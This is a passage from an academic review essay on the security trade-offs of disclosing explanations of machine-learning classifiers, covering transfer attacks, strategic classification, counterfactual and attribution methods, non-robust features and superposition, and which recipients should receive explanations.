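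This history is weaker evidence about withholding explanations from outsiders. The attackers in Athalye and colleagues' work had the model's weights, so they could build a substitute for the missing gradient. An outsider who can only send queries has less to work with. However, Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign of hidden gradients when attacks that don't use the gradient do better than attacks that do. Against such a model, an outsider may lose little by not seeing the gradient.

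### Keeping quiet about a defence

Keeping some information secret improved security in one large experiment. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether an operator should tell attackers that a model is defended. The experiment used nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers, some trained normally and others hardened against adversarial examples. Eighteen of the models served as surrogates and the rest as targets.

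Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate matched the target. On CIFAR-10, an attack called VNI-FGSM made defended targets misclassify 15.68% of pictures when the attacker used an undefended surrogate and 29.47% when the attacker used a defended one. An attacker therefore has a reason to find out which kind of model the operator uses.

Fenaux and colleagues turned these results into a game. The operator fields an undefended or a defended model, and the attacker chooses an undefended or a defended surrogate. Under secrecy, neither knows the other's choice, while under disclosure the attacker sees the operator's choice before choosing. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassifies under VNI-FGSM. The attacker wants a high percentage and the operator a low one.

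| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Under disclosure, the attacker matches the attack to the target model. The error rate is then 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the operator chooses the defended model.

Under secrecy, she can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability that she fields an undefended model. The expected error rate depends on the surrogate:

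- With an undefended surrogate, it is 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q.
- With a defended surrogate, it is 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

The attacker will choose whichever is higher. As q rises from zero, the higher of the two falls until they are equal, and then it starts to rise. The operator's best choice is therefore the point where they are equal:

30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q, so q = 6.40 / 29.72 ≈ 0.2153

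The defender should use an undefended model 21.53% of the time, which gives an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The attacker's best reply is to use an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. Disclosure raises the error rate to 36.41%, which is about 17 more errors in a test set of 5,000 pictures.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure left the operator worse off in 11 of 18 cases, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points. In a more realistic version where attackers could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure left the operator no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

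Fenaux and colleagues' figures suggest that the reason to field an undefended model is its better accuracy on ordinary pictures. Without an attack, undefended ImageNet models misclassified 24.22% of pictures and defended ones 28.34%. With a defended surrogate, the VNI-FGSM attack added 10.62 points to the undefended models' errors and 8.07 to the defended models' errors. The undefended models still made fewer errors in total, but only because they started with fewer. If we count only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model is better against both surrogates, so the operator would always field it and would lose nothing by disclosing that choice.

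The game also assumes that attackers alter every picture. By the same figures, if they alter fewer than about 13%, the undefended model makes fewer errors whichever surrogate they use, and disclosure again adds no errors. Above that share, a public fixed choice does raise the error rate, by at most about 0.8 points, when attackers alter 16% of pictures.

Secrecy may add more security against attackers who don't consider the operator's choice. Fenaux and colleagues note that researchers have usually tested transfer attacks with undefended surrogates only. An attacker who does the same would gain 13.79 points on CIFAR-10 by learning that the target is defended and switching to a defended surrogate. But attackers can switch without being told. On CIFAR-10, a defended surrogate is the best choice for VNI-FGSM when both sides choose well, so the operator's secrecy adds nothing in that case.

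### What the game says about explanations

Fenaux and colleagues studied the disclosure of one fact about the whole system, that a defence exists. An explanation of why a particular input fools the model gives an attacker different information, which may be much more or much less useful. Their experiment shows that even a small disclosure can reduce security, but the 1.04 points don't estimate how much an explanation would reduce it.

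Fenaux and colleagues also let the openly defended side commit only to a fixed choice, always defended or always undefended. An operator could instead publish her random policy and keep each draw secret. They don't analyse this option, but by the minimax theorem, a player in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices loses nothing by announcing the best random policy in advance.

Suppose that, on ImageNet, the operator announces that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time and draws again at random for every picture. The attacker knows this probability, q, but still gets 36.07% with either surrogate. The operator would therefore lose the 0.34 points by giving up randomness or revealing each draw, not by disclosing the policy.

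This is close to Kerckhoffs's original arrangement, with the policy as the public design and the draw as the key. The draw is easy to replace because the operator makes a new one each time, and earlier draws don't help predict the next. This openness requires the operator to keep both models running. The theorem also applies only when one side's gain is the other's loss, which is doubtful when honest people are affected too.

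### When people adapt to a rule

Researchers in strategic classification study people who change their features to get a favourable decision, such as applicants who open extra credit cards to look more creditworthy. The researchers ask whether the decision-maker should publish the rule.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. A positive value means that secrecy causes more errors than it prevents. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits the 2021 paper as the first to show this can happen.

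A hypothetical bank gives each applicant a score, and applicants who score at least 60 are creditworthy. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points with tricks that don't make them more creditworthy, but they will do so only if they expect it to get them the loan. Applicants who don't know the cut-off for a loan guess 2 points too low.

| Bank's cut-off | What applicants believe | Wrong decisions |
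|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | Accepts applicants from 50 to 60, who aren't creditworthy |
| 60 | 58 | None |
| 70 | 70 | None |
| 70 | 68 | Rejects applicants from 60 to 70, who are creditworthy |

Secrecy protects a bank that sets its cut-off at 60 without allowing for tricks. Applicants from 50 to 58 who try to reach the cut-off stop at 58, so the bank rejects them. If a bank has already allowed for tricks by setting its cut-off at 70, secrecy makes it reject creditworthy applicants. The bank expects them to raise their scores to 70, but those below 68 stop at 68, and those from 68 to 70 think they have already passed.

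The applicants misjudged the cut-off by only 2 points, but the bank wrongly rejects everyone in a range of 10 points. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome changes the enlargement set. They prove that a public rule would have accepted all of these people and that a secret rule rejects them all. Secrecy therefore helps if most of them are unqualified and hurts if most are qualified.

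Secrecy is therefore certain to raise the error rate, making the price of opacity positive, if the enlargement set contains more than twice the share of applicants that the public rule gets wrong. Suppose that the bank makes mistakes on 5% of applicants when its rule is public, and secrecy changes the outcome for 15%. At most 5 of those 15 percentage points can be corrections of earlier mistakes, so at least 10 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 5 points.

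Ghalme and colleagues also simulated the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform. The classifier was designed to withstand manipulation, and applicants learned its rule from examples of other people's outcomes. Keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than any real applicant is likely to see.

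The harm fell most heavily on people with few connections. When simulated applicants had few examples, a secret rule rejected about half the qualified people whom a public rule would have accepted. One applicant would have got the loan with her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and was refused too. People also work together to try to uncover secret rules. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign in which volunteers donated their data to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score.

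The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) gives the general reason why publishing a rule can help: the decision-maker can then predict how people will respond. A bank that hides its rule from applicants, for example, does not know what they will do.

### Revealing last year's rule, or part of this year's

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied a decision-maker who is still learning the right rule, from one applicant at a time. Applicants see only past rules, such as a university's cut-off from last year, and respond to a weighted average of them. Each rule's weight is γ times that of the rule that came after it, so applicants would look only at the latest rule if γ = 0, and older rules still count heavily if γ is near 1.

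Keeping the current rule secret instead of publishing it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some cases (about 10 when γ = 0.9) and by k in others. Here k is the largest number of different applications that people can alter into the same one.

The factor k arises because a secret rule distorts the data the decision-maker learns from. If applicants know the rule and can't pass, they don't change their applications, so the decision-maker sees their true features. If they have to guess the rule, they may change their applications anyway, and an altered application could have come from any of k originals.

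These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes once people had adapted to it. A decision-maker who already knew that rule could use it every time and make no mistakes, with or without secrecy. Secrecy can cause extra mistakes when the decision-maker is still learning and applicants have to guess the rule, so it matters most to operators who keep updating their models.

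The operator can also reveal part of the current rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the decision-maker announce several possible rules, one of which must be the real one. They assume that people will make an effort only if it guarantees success under every announced rule. For example, a company might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates must then be ready for both, and those who are weak in one may decide that preparing isn't worth it.

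Each extra rule announced deters more people. This improves accuracy if those people are mostly unqualified and reduces it if they are mostly qualified, so neither complete secrecy nor complete openness is best in general. In one artificial dataset, a classifier that ignored manipulation was right 62.9% of the time, while a fully public classifier that allowed for manipulation was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%.

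The effect of secrecy also depends on what applicants are uncertain about. Suppose the bank uses a cut-off of 67 but says only that it lies between 67 and 70. Cautious applicants aim for 70, so those below 60 don't try, and the bank makes no mistakes. It could do equally well by openly setting the cut-off at 70. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding the exact cut-off works like making manipulation harder, and can't raise the best achievable accuracy above what it would be if nobody manipulated their features. Uncertainty about how much each feature counts can do more, because it can deter people with some combinations of features and not others.

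The decision-maker also has to plan the uncertainty in advance. Hikri and Rosenfeld compared two classifiers on US employment data. One was trained together with its announced range of rules, and the other was trained for full openness and made vague afterwards. As they allowed more vagueness, the first became more accurate up to a point, while the second soon fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing on this balanced data. Adding secrecy to a finished model may therefore reduce its accuracy, at least when people respond as cautiously as the simulated people did.

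### Where honest applicants differ from attackers

These results apply well to loan applications but poorly to malware detection. Publishing the rule helped the bank in Ghalme and colleagues' paper because creditworthy applicants needed to know it to get the right decision. A malware author should never get past the detector. If only attackers respond to an explanation, secrecy can't cause an honest person to respond wrongly, so the main argument for openness in this literature doesn't apply.

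Attackers are also harder to deter with partial information. A job candidate who may face either of two tests has to prepare for both because she has one chance. A spammer who is unsure which of two changes will get a message through can try one and then the other, since a failed attempt has almost no consequences for him. Hikri and Rosenfeld's method relies on caution and would probably work much less well on him, unless the operator could penalize failed attempts heavily.

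Models of strategic classification also restrict what people can do. Shao and colleagues point out that the applicants in their model differ from the attackers in research on adversarial examples, because applicants make only the changes that give them the best chance under the rule as they understand it. An attacker who wants to cause any mistake has no such restriction. A bank can perhaps predict which scores applicants will raise, but the operator of an image classifier would have to anticipate every small change to the 150,000 numbers that make up an image.

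Many systems deal with both honest people and attackers. Suppose a malware detector blocks 100 programs, each from a different developer who could get it accepted only by learning why it was blocked. If 60 of the programs are malicious and 40 are harmless, secrecy keeps out all 100, including the 40 that should have been accepted. If letting in one malicious program is as bad as blocking 50 harmless ones, secrecy does more good than harm unless more than 98% of the programs are harmless. This count should exclude attackers who could learn the same thing from queries or a surrogate model, since secrecy wouldn't stop them.

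## Explanations designed to leave the attack out

An operator can edit an explanation instead of releasing it in full or withholding it. A loan applicant could still learn how to get approved, and an analyst could still see what mattered in a picture, but an attacker would find little to use. Several explanation methods already do something like this, although most were designed to improve advice or privacy rather than to prevent evasion. An edit is worth making if it hinders attackers more than it hinders honest recipients.

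### Counterfactuals that look real

A search for the nearest input with a different output usually finds an adversarial example when the input is a photograph. *CounterFlow* (2026) therefore adds a condition to the search:

minimise over x′:  d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y* and q(x′) > t

Here q(x′) measures how common inputs like x′ are among real examples of the wanted class y*, and t is a threshold. A panda covered in faint noise is very unusual among photographs of gibbons, so the search rejects it and continues until it finds something that looks like a gibbon. The correct label for that image has probably changed too, so it is no longer an attack.

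Nobody knows q exactly, so *CounterFlow* approximates it with a generative model. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes ACE, a method by Jeanneret and colleagues that uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. ACE searches for an adversarial change, but it filters each candidate before classifying it. The filter adds random noise, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. This also removes faint patterns, so the search has to find a change that remains after filtering, such as a different facial expression.

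Methods that require explanations to show realistic changes leave out the direction of a faint attack on a photograph. They do much less for a loan application, because an applicant with two more pets is realistic, and the explanation can still advise applicants to claim pets they don't have. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) treats realism as staying close to the data and not looking like an outlier, and a false application can easily meet both conditions.

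A realistic counterfactual still shows a point on the far side of the decision boundary. In their survey of privacy attacks, Oksuz and colleagues note that realism made Aïvodji and colleagues' copying attack more effective. Some methods achieve realism by using real people's data. One, NICE, starts from the nearest training record that got a different decision, according to *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026). A refused applicant might then learn something about an accepted applicant's finances.

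Realism also disadvantages the honest recipient, because a realistic counterfactual is usually further from her application than the nearest one and may include changes she doesn't need to make. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces a path of counterfactuals from her own application towards a typical accepted one, and she can stop wherever she likes. But a path contains more points than a single counterfactual, so an attacker can probably learn more about the boundary from it.

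The explanation may also describe the generative model as much as the classifier it is supposed to explain. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) compares three ways of producing counterfactuals as feedback for training a classifier. One searches inside a generative model, so its counterfactuals depend on how good that model is. The classifier learned more from a method that searches the features directly and aims to be faithful to the classifier.

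### Attributions that follow the data

An operator can restrict attributions in a similar way, by keeping only the part that lies along directions in which real data vary. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in real photographs, and a linear model gives them weights of 5 and −3. Only the sum of the weights, 2, then affects the model's output for a real photograph. Projecting the weights onto the direction in which both pixels change equally gives attributions of 1 and 1, which also sum to 2.

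The table compares this model with one whose weights really are 1 and 1. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

| Weights | Projected attribution | Best possible attack raises the score by | Attack that follows the attribution raises it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −3 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The projected attribution correctly predicts how each model responds to every change found in real photographs. It also hides the better attack on the first model, which raises one pixel and lowers the other. But an engineer who sees only the projected attributions can't see the attack's direction or cause, and can't tell the two models apart, although one model's score is four times as easy to change. An attacker who can see a model's scores needs only three queries to find both of its weights.

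Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, represent a picture by a short list of numbers that describes realistic pictures, then run something like an adversarial attack on that list instead of on the pixels. They compare the original picture with the result and score each of a set of descriptors, which for a face might include smiling or wearing glasses. The recipient learns which descriptors mattered without getting a list of pixels to change. To use this information, an attacker would have to find a change that affects one of those descriptors but not the correct answer.

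### Advice that makes the applicant a better risk

For loan applications, the operator can filter out misleading advice by checking how each suggested change would affect the true outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup proposed this in two papers on algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to reverse an automated decision. One of them, *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), recommends only actions that improve both the model's prediction and the true outcome. It also offers a looser rule that allows changes only to causes of the outcome.

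*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) goes further by not tailoring the advice to a particular model. It recommends changes that would make the applicant more likely to repay, and asks the bank to use a decision system that still predicts accurately after people have followed the advice. With such a system, an applicant who has really improved will also be likely to get the loan. The table shows how the two approaches would treat three changes.

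| Change | Does the current model approve? | Is the applicant more likely to repay? | 2021 method | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €5,000 more | Yes | Yes | Recommends it | Recommends it |
| Claim two more pets | Yes | No | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Pay off a debt that the model ignores | No | Yes | Leaves it out | Can recommend it, if the bank's system will recognise the improvement |

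Advice of this kind takes the correct label into account, so it leaves out the directions that only fool the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) designs the model and the advice together, and reports that this substantially reduces the incentive for gaming and improves the model's predictions. An applicant can still lie about her salary, but the bank knows which entries its advice encourages people to change and can check those.

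The main practical difficulty is knowing what causes what. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee that advice will succeed without the true equations that connect the features. They instead offer methods that work with high probability, including one that estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. A bank might have the data for that, but the operator of an image classifier has no comparable list of causes for 150,000 pixels.

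The advice also leaves out information that honest applicants need. If a model rejects a woman partly because of her sex, improvement-focused advice will tell her to earn more but won't mention her sex, because that isn't something to improve. She may never learn that she has grounds to complain. König and colleagues distinguish giving advice from auditing a model, and an auditor would need the unfiltered explanation.

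An explanation that leaves the attack out also doesn't help much when a creditworthy applicant is refused by mistake. She needs to know what misled the model, not how to become a better risk. Any change that gets her accepted will alter the model's output but not the correct answer, and so will a change that gets a fraudster accepted. It is therefore hard to help her without also helping the fraudster, unless someone checks her case by hand.

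### Rounding, short lists and noise

Coarser explanations need no causal knowledge. How much they hinder an attacker depends on what the attack requires. In the earlier linear model with 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who knew every sign could raise the score by 1.0, which is a hundred times the standard deviation of the change from guessing the signs at random.

Rounding the weights is nearly useless in this case, because the attacker needs only their signs. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 changes nothing, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns every weight into zero, leaving no explanation. The operator would do better to publish the size of each weight without its sign. This still shows which features mattered, but it hides from the analyst, as well as the attacker, whether each one counted for or against the decision.

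Rounding a threshold slows an attacker only slightly. If a bank says "about €5,000 more" and the true figure is between €4,000 and €5,000, an attacker who can halve the range with each query will find it to the nearest euro in ten queries. An honest applicant who relies on the rounded figure may spend months earning several hundred euros more than she needed.

A list of the ten most important features gives an attacker little help when thousands of features each matter a little. In the linear model, ten correct signs raise the score by only 0.001, less than an attacker might gain by luck. The list also explains almost nothing about that model. A short list is most informative when a few features dominate, as in a malware detector with yes-or-no features, but then it may contain everything the attacker needs.

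An explanation can be too noisy to help a person but still be useful to a program. Suppose the operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each weight before showing it. The noise is five times as large as the weight, so each sign is right only 58% of the time, which tells a person little about any one feature. But an attacker who follows all 10,000 signs still raises the score by 0.16 on average, 16 times the standard deviation of the change from random guessing. If the attacker averages 100 noisy explanations, 98% of the signs will be right and the score will rise by 0.95.

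Oksuz and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. Noise on individual features may stop an attacker from using an explanation to choose the next query, but the explanation can still supply gradients. They also warn that attackers can aggregate repeated noisy explanations. Their survey covers several tests of such measures, all against privacy attacks or attempts to copy a model.

| Measure | Attacker's aim | Result |
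|---|---|---|
| Clipping, masking and noise on attributions | Detect training records | Leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average |
| Small calculated disturbance of the explanation | Copy the model | The attack's accuracy changed by only 0.49 and 0.65 percentage points on two datasets |
| Noise on the model's confidence scores, with attributions left alone | Detect training records | Attackers who used the attributions still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 |
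| Counterfactuals with differential privacy | Copy the model | The attacker's advantage from counterfactuals shrank towards zero, and they kept some of their usefulness |

The good results may not carry over to evasion, though the XRand paper tests its randomised attribution method against attackers who use attributions to plan backdoors, which is closer to evasion. None of these measures stops attackers from deriving their own explanations from the model's ordinary predictions.

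A smoother explanation can also hide attacks from the defender. In an earlier survey of security analytics, also called *SoK*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues compared attributions for normal and adversarial samples. The spread of scores differed between the two when they used plain gradients, but there was no statistically significant difference with Integrated Gradients. An operator who switches to the smoother method to deny attackers the raw gradient might therefore lose a way of detecting attacks.

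### Differential privacy and true but partial reasons

Differential privacy is the only one of these measures with a formal guarantee. A randomised procedure has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs S,

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^η · P(output from D′ is in S)

The number η sets how strict the guarantee is. At η = 0.1, including one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. A bank that trains its model this way can compute any explanation from the model alone without weakening the protection of its training records.

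Differential privacy hides what a single record contributes but not general patterns, and a weakness that attackers can exploit is usually a general pattern. If hundreds of records make a model too favourable to people who hide their savings, it will probably still be too favourable after private training, and a faithful explanation will still show it. Private training can also make the model worse. In tests by Liu and colleagues that Oksuz and colleagues cite, private training with practical settings made training records harder to detect but could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations.

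*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* takes a different approach, Faithful Defense, which adds no noise. It works on models made of logical rules, whose decisions often have several true explanations each. The method chooses explanations that together reveal as little as possible of the decision boundary. For example, the operator of the earlier spam filter could always disclose {link, sender} and never {link, wording}, at least until a spammer forged a known sender.

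Faithful Defense shows that an operator can leave something out of an explanation without saying anything false, because the chosen rule is enough for the decision by itself. This is much harder for neural networks, where the part the operator would like to leave out may have contributed most to the decision.

### When the hidden part did most of the work

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that this is the normal situation. The argument starts from two definitions. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let g(x) be a feature, meaning any number computed from the input x.

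- The feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive, so that the feature tends to point to the correct class.
- It is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an attacker has made the worst change the perturbation budget allows.

A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label, but an adversary can remove that correlation by slightly changing the input. In an invented example, a model tells cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1) by two independent features, each of which follows a bell curve within each class. The best weight for each feature is its average for cats divided by its variance.

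| Feature | Average for cats | Average for dogs | Standard deviation within a class | Accuracy when used alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 1 | −1 | 1 | 84.1% | 1 |
| Faint texture | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 40 |

With both features, the model is right 98.7% of the time. For a typical cat, the ears contribute 1 × 1 = 1 to the score and the texture contributes 40 × 0.1 = 4. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.2, the texture goes from 0.1 to −0.1, which is typical of a dog, while the ears only go from 1 to 0.8. The score falls from 5 to −3.2, and the model's accuracy under attack is 7.6%.

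An explanation that mentions only the ears would make sense to a person, but it would account for one fifth of the score. A projection onto the main directions in which the data vary would produce that explanation, because the texture accounts for only 0.6% of the total variance. In the two-pixel example, the hidden direction had no effect on real photographs, whereas here the hidden feature has the largest effect on the score for every ordinary picture.

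Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If so, an operator who filters out what people can't understand gives recipients a false account of the decision. The applicant may follow advice about something that hardly affected the decision, and the engineer may approve a model that works for reasons she has never seen. This objection would hold even if there were no attackers, because it applies to honest use of the explanation.

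### The relabelled-data experiment

The objection depends on whether real models use such features on ordinary inputs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a model on nothing else:

1. They took a photograph from the training data, such as a dog, and chose a wrong class for it, such as "cat".
2. They changed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary model classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
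3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training data.
4. They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

To a person, every label in the new training data looks wrong. One version assigns the wrong class at random, so the visible content of a picture is almost useless for predicting its label. The other follows a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A model that learned from the visible content in this second version would call normal dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The table shows how often models trained on the new data classified normal photographs correctly.

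| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed-rule result is especially striking because the visible content pushed the model toward wrong answers. The faint changes must contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs and help classify them.

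In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust model, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from the data rather than the training method. They also trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

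### Replies to the experiment

Other researchers accepted the numbers but disputed how much they prove. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other models and are no use for training a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can have other causes, but say their point requires only that useful non-robust features exist. Goh found that some visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled pictures and can account for a small part of the accuracy. That criticism doesn't apply to the pictures relabelled by a fixed rule, where such information would lower the accuracy.

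*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether non-robust features are beyond human understanding. It hypothesises that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a faithful explanation could make more sense to people than Ilyas and colleagues expect, but it would also show an attacker which of these details to blur.

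*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of pictures from them alone, not just predict a particular set of labels. The test would help show how general these features are, but a classifier can rely on a feature that is useless for every other task, and a faithful explanation would still have to mention it.

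*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one set of weights. An explanation of why the model classified an ordinary picture as it did can leave out a bug with little harm, because the bug played no part in the classification. But if the explanation filters out a non-robust feature, it may hide the main reason for the classification.

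### Overlapping features inside the network

Recent work on superposition offers a third possibility, in which the parts are meaningful but their combination isn't. A layer of a network represents features as directions in a space with a limited number of dimensions. If the network needs more features than it has dimensions, some of these directions have to overlap. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

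reading of j = a(j) + sum over other features i of a(i) × overlap(i, j)

where a(i) is how active feature i is. The sum is interference from other features. Suppose that "gibbon" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the reading for "gibbon", but activating all 50 adds 0.5. Ordinary photographs activate few features at a time, so this rarely causes trouble. An attacker can activate the right 50 together.

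Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that represent 100 features with only 20 numbers. Networks that packed in more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training made networks pack in fewer. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a larger image network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that their features overlap less. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once.

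Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks on small artificial networks from the overlaps between the networks' features. The changes that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction as the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When a network had enough dimensions to avoid overlaps, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred 5% of the time between networks whose features were arranged differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data had forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement.

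Results for image classifiers were less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a bottleneck that represented the ten CIFAR-10 classes with only two numbers. An attack that made it label a truck as a car also changed the scores for horse and ship, and across attacks the correlation between such side effects and the predicted ones was 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-number network classified 58.7% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network, so the strongest evidence comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use. However, strong weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without such a bottleneck. Both papers present superposition as a cause of adversarial examples but don't show that it is the only one.

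If superposition is the cause, a faithful explanation of an attacked panda image might list 50 unrelated features, each of which contributed a little to "gibbon". A person could understand every feature on the list and still not see why the model chose "gibbon". Stevinson and colleagues expect such attacks to lie outside the range of natural data, because natural inputs don't activate features in these combinations. A filter based on realistic data would then leave explanations of ordinary pictures fairly accurate, but it would remove the real reason from explanations of adversarial ones, where engineers most need it.

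### Changing the model instead

Ilyas and colleagues propose changing what the model uses. In the example with cats and dogs, a linear model that has to withstand changes of 0.2 does best when it ignores the texture, because an attacker can always reverse it. The model then uses only the ears, so an explanation that mentions only the ears is both readable and faithful. Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls from 98.7% to 84.1%, while accuracy under attack rises from 7.6% to 78.8%.

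Robust training also makes the model's gradient easier to read. The average cat and the average dog differ mostly in the ears. The original model's gradient is 83 degrees away from that difference, so it points almost entirely at the texture. For the robust model, the angle is 6 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for data in two bell-shaped clusters, robust training can bring the gradient closer to the line between the two averages. Stevinson and colleagues cite several experiments on real networks that support this, having found meaningful patterns in the gradients of adversarially trained models.

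Gorton and Lewis attribute both the benefit and the cost to superposition. A network with fewer overlapping features is easier to interpret and harder to attack, but it can represent fewer features, so it may need to be larger to do the same job. If they are right, interpretability research and robustness research have much the same goal.

A readable explanation is also less useful to an attacker when the model is robust. The attacker can see that the ears matter and how to change them, but a change within the perturbation budget usually won't flip the output. A change large enough to flip it would often make the cat look like a dog, so the new label would be correct. The nearest counterfactual is then a real explanation, and the operator has less reason to hide it.

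This works only for attacks that the training covered. A model that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone adds a sticker or crops the picture. Robust models also make many mistakes. Chen and colleagues' method got only about half of the attacked pictures right on seven of its eight test sets, and Fenaux and colleagues' hardened ImageNet models misclassified about 36% of pictures after a transfer attack. When a picture still fools a hardened model, a faithful explanation has to include whatever the attacker exploited.

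## Who should receive which explanation

If an operator can't remove the information in an explanation that would help an attacker, it can still choose who sees the explanation. In their 2026 survey of privacy attacks, Oksuz and colleagues don't call any explanation method safe for end users or fit only for owners, because exposure depends on the deployment and the recipient. Choosing by recipient works well for people the operator knows and can hold to account, such as its own engineers, but it works worst for the person affected by the decision, because that person may also be the attacker.

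### What each recipient needs

A person affected by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, needs enough information to contest it or act on it. She usually needs the location ("your number of open loans"), sometimes the direction ("one loan fewer"), and rarely the cause. Her explanation is also the easiest to leak, because she is free to show it to anyone and the operator often has only a login to verify her identity.

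A security analyst has to decide quickly whether an alarm is real, and knowing which features triggered it may not be enough. In their 2022 survey of explanations in computer security, Nadeem and colleagues trained a detector of malicious network traffic and used SHAP to explain one of its false alarms. SHAP highlighted a connection state coded as 54 and 186 bytes sent, which would probably mean little to an analyst. The detector had made the mistake because those values appeared almost exclusively in malicious traffic in its training data. An analyst therefore needs to see similar past cases alongside the features. The choice of method also matters, since the top three features according to SHAP and LIME had a disagreement rate of 25.5% over 140 connections. Oksuz and colleagues list the usual precautions to keep the analyst's reports from leaking, such as encrypting them, deleting them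 after a time and logging who reads them.

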